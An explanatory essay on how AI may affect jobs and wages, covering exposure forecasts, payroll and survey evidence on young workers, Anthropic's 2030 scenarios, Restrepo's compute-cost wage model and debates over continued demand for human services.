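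A system first built to do work nobody did may later take over work that people do. Suppose a marketplace pays translators $300,000 a year for its contracts and help pages. Replacing them with a system that costs $1 million and lasts two years would lose money. But having its whole catalogue in Polish is worth $2 million to the company, so it builds the system for that. Moving the contracts onto the system then costs only another $50,000.

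Suppose a company uses an AI system to translate a large volume of text but still employs translators for its contracts. Whether they keep their jobs depends on whether the system is good enough for contracts and whether the company will accept the risk of errors. If the system replaced them, usage statistics would barely change, because the contracts would add very little to the volume it already translates.

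### What exposure forecasts count

An exposure forecast starts from what people earn now, so it stays within the limit on direct displacement. SemiAnalysis builds its $1.5 trillion estimate from official employment and wage figures and the O*NET list of workers' tasks. If an occupation has 100,000 workers earning $60,000 each, and AI can credibly do tasks that take 30% of their time, this kind of calculation counts $1.8 billion in wages as exposed.

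SemiAnalysis uses six levels to rank evidence that AI can do a task. Benchmarks are at the bottom, followed by companies' claims about what their products can do. The headline figure requires evidence from at least the fourth level, where a business says it uses AI for the work. A company successfully defending AI's work in court would be stronger evidence, and an insurer agreeing to cover the risk would be the strongest. SemiAnalysis has found neither so far.

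The $1.5 trillion is roughly 8% of what American workers earn, if labour receives 60% of a GDP of just over $30 trillion. SemiAnalysis calls its monitor a map of pressure, "not a forecast of layoffs", and says most of its evidence shows AI helping workers instead of replacing them. The figure is best read as an estimate of how much labour AI could displace directly. It excludes AI-only output and the indirect effects of that output on jobs, good or bad.

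Exposure is also a poor predictor of who would lose. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model jobs as bundles of tasks. They group about 19,000 tasks into 38 categories and find that a single category takes more than half the working time in only 2% of occupations. If AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who was unusually good at it loses, while a colleague who is better with clients can spend more time on client work.

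In these projections, people who excel at processing information leave the most exposed office jobs and take pay cuts, while those who excel at dealing with customers stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who move into these jobs after AI removes the part they were bad at. These results come from a model that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so they are weak evidence about total employment. But they show why a single exposure score for an occupation can hide both winners and losers.

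### Employment and pay so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Employment in the sample has grown by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Even the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of widespread displacement.

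Among people aged 22 to 25, employment since 2022 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and risen by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, a shortfall of 19%, compared with 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, so the shortfall is mostly in jobs that young people would otherwise have started.

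The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. This measure can make an occupation look more automated than it is, because it can include AI-only output. A tenant who asks Claude to explain a lease adds to the recorded use of AI in legal work, even if the tenant would never have paid a lawyer. However, young workers' employment shows much the same pattern when the researchers rank occupations by what AI could do rather than by how people use it.

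There are better reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap:

| Comparison for ages 22 to 25 | Gap between most and least exposed fifths |
|---|---|
| ADP, 2022 to mid-2026 | 18 points |
| The same, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024 | 13 points |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points |

The adjustment for education may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at what people learn in formal education. The difference from the national survey is harder to dismiss. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces it mainly to the education, health care and public administration sectors. The paper also reports that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

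Exposed occupations also did unusually well in the pandemic, so some of their later decline was a return to normal. But the gap has since grown about 17 points wider than it was before the pandemic. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

Pay has changed much less. SemiAnalysis notes that average wages can rise in exposed sectors just because the lowest-paid workers have gone. To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed in the same firm and at new hires. Real base pay grew somewhat more slowly for those who stayed in exposed jobs, and starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the most exposed jobs.

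*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a Danish survey of chatbot use to compare how users' and non-users' earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT arrived. By December 2024 the average difference was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

Workers' tasks had changed more than their pay. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers had not promoted chatbots reported new tasks, compared with about 17% of those whose employers had. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which helps explain why their hours did not fall.

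Denmark has also seen a fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut more young staff or hire fewer of them than other workplaces. Something other than AI may be reducing entry-level hiring, or AI may be affecting firms that have not adopted it, for example because managers expect to need fewer juniors soon and delay hiring. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss that effect. The Danish data also end in 2024, and the American gap has continued to widen since then.

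### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's economists, models three paths for how AI might affect jobs in the United States by the end of the decade. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group, and workers who lose those jobs have to look for new ones, mostly in the other group.

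| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
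| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, unemployment would be 3.8%. Other workers gain because demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer, and because displaced office workers are slow to move into their jobs. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The model weights each task by its share of spending in 2024, just as forecasts based on Hulten's theorem use earlier spending shares, so AI-only output adds nothing to GDP in the scenarios. This is reasonable for direct displacement, since such output replaces no workers. But the scenarios also omit the jobs that new products might create and those that might be lost if new products draw spending away from existing ones.

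AI-only output could also distort a forecast if the inputs include it. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of labour tasks and automates three-quarters of these, and new human tasks offset a quarter of the loss, so people lose a net 6.8% of their tasks. Suppose a forecaster took the 12% from usage data, and a quarter of that usage was for work nobody would have paid a person to do. The correct share would be 9%, and the net loss about 5.1%. Korinek and colleagues use observed AI use to set their starting point in 2026, so how much of that use is new work matters for models like theirs.

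The scenarios also leave out weak demand. Nolan points out that people who lose their jobs would normally spend less, which would lead to further job losses. She also cites an essay by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who doubt that growth will reach double digits within a decade. Growth that fast would require, among other things, that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. That condition is hard to meet if much of the extra output is worth little to buyers.

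Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from outside economists that the company has not yet addressed. Some questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### Wages when computers can do everything

Restrepo's model describes an economy after 2030 in which computers can do all valuable work. People still earn wages, up to the cost of having computers do the same work, because computing is scarce and using it for one job means not using it for another.

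Suppose it takes 500 chip-hours to do what a nurse does in an hour, and each chip-hour could produce 10 cents of output elsewhere. The nurse saves $50 of computing an hour, so competition between employers sets the wage at $50. If computers do no nursing, the wage is below $50, since otherwise employers would switch to computers. When the number of chips doubles, total income from chips roughly doubles but the nurse's wage does not rise, so labour's share of income falls towards zero in the long run.

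In this model, AI-only output can protect wages. Suppose companies find a new use for computing, such as detecting cancers no doctor could see, and it raises the value of a chip-hour to 20 cents. Replacing the nurse would then cost $100 an hour, so the limit on the nurse's wage doubles. The new use competes for chips with automation, but also with AI that helps nurses do their jobs.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before this kind of AI existed. If 1% of them, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce 1% of what all workers used to earn. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages must be at least as high as before.

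The argument is about total wages, so particular groups can still lose badly. It also assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. If the zone needed land or energy that data centre operators would pay more for, its workers might not be able to live as they did before.

The path to this economy also affects wages and how much time workers have to adjust. If a shortage of computing holds automation back, total wages rise steadily and workers have time to move between tasks. If computing is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms instead, each breakthrough can let AI take over a task all at once. Workers then face a sudden pay cut when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

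### Whether people will keep paying for people

Economic Forces argues against the popular comparison of workers to horses, whose numbers on American farms collapsed after tractors arrived. Demand for labour would disappear only if none of the money people spend went to workers at any stage of production. If AI took over 85% of the economy completely and 30% of spending on the rest still went to workers, labour would receive 4.5% of all income. Labour's share today is 60%, so the economy would have to be about 13 times as large for workers to earn as much in total as they do now.

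The 4.5% depends on people continuing to spend 15% of their money on things such as elder care, teaching and live performance. The essay's evidence is that people have bought more services as they became richer. It cites research in which rising incomes explain more than 75% of the long-run shift in spending from farming to manufacturing to services, and changes in relative prices explain a smaller part.

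According to Economic Forces, Philip Trammell expects the share of spending that goes to human services to shrink because AI will keep inventing products that compete with them. He compares this to Coca-Cola, whose original drink once had half the American soda market and now has less than a fifth, largely because there are so many alternatives. AI-only output matters most to jobs in this argument because each product that people could never have made gives buyers another reason to spend less on people's work.

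Imas replies that buyers value some things because a person made them. In experiments, people paid more for artwork when others could not have it, and this premium was 44% for human-made work but 21% for AI-generated work. This conflicts with Restrepo's assumption that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. For example, a computer might match everything a therapist says and still not satisfy someone who wants a human therapist.

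Experiments with artwork are weak evidence of how people would spend their money in a much richer economy. Household spending would be a better test. AI can already offer music, tutoring and companionship at very low prices, so economists could track whether people who use these services spend less on concerts, teachers and carers, or keep paying for them as well.
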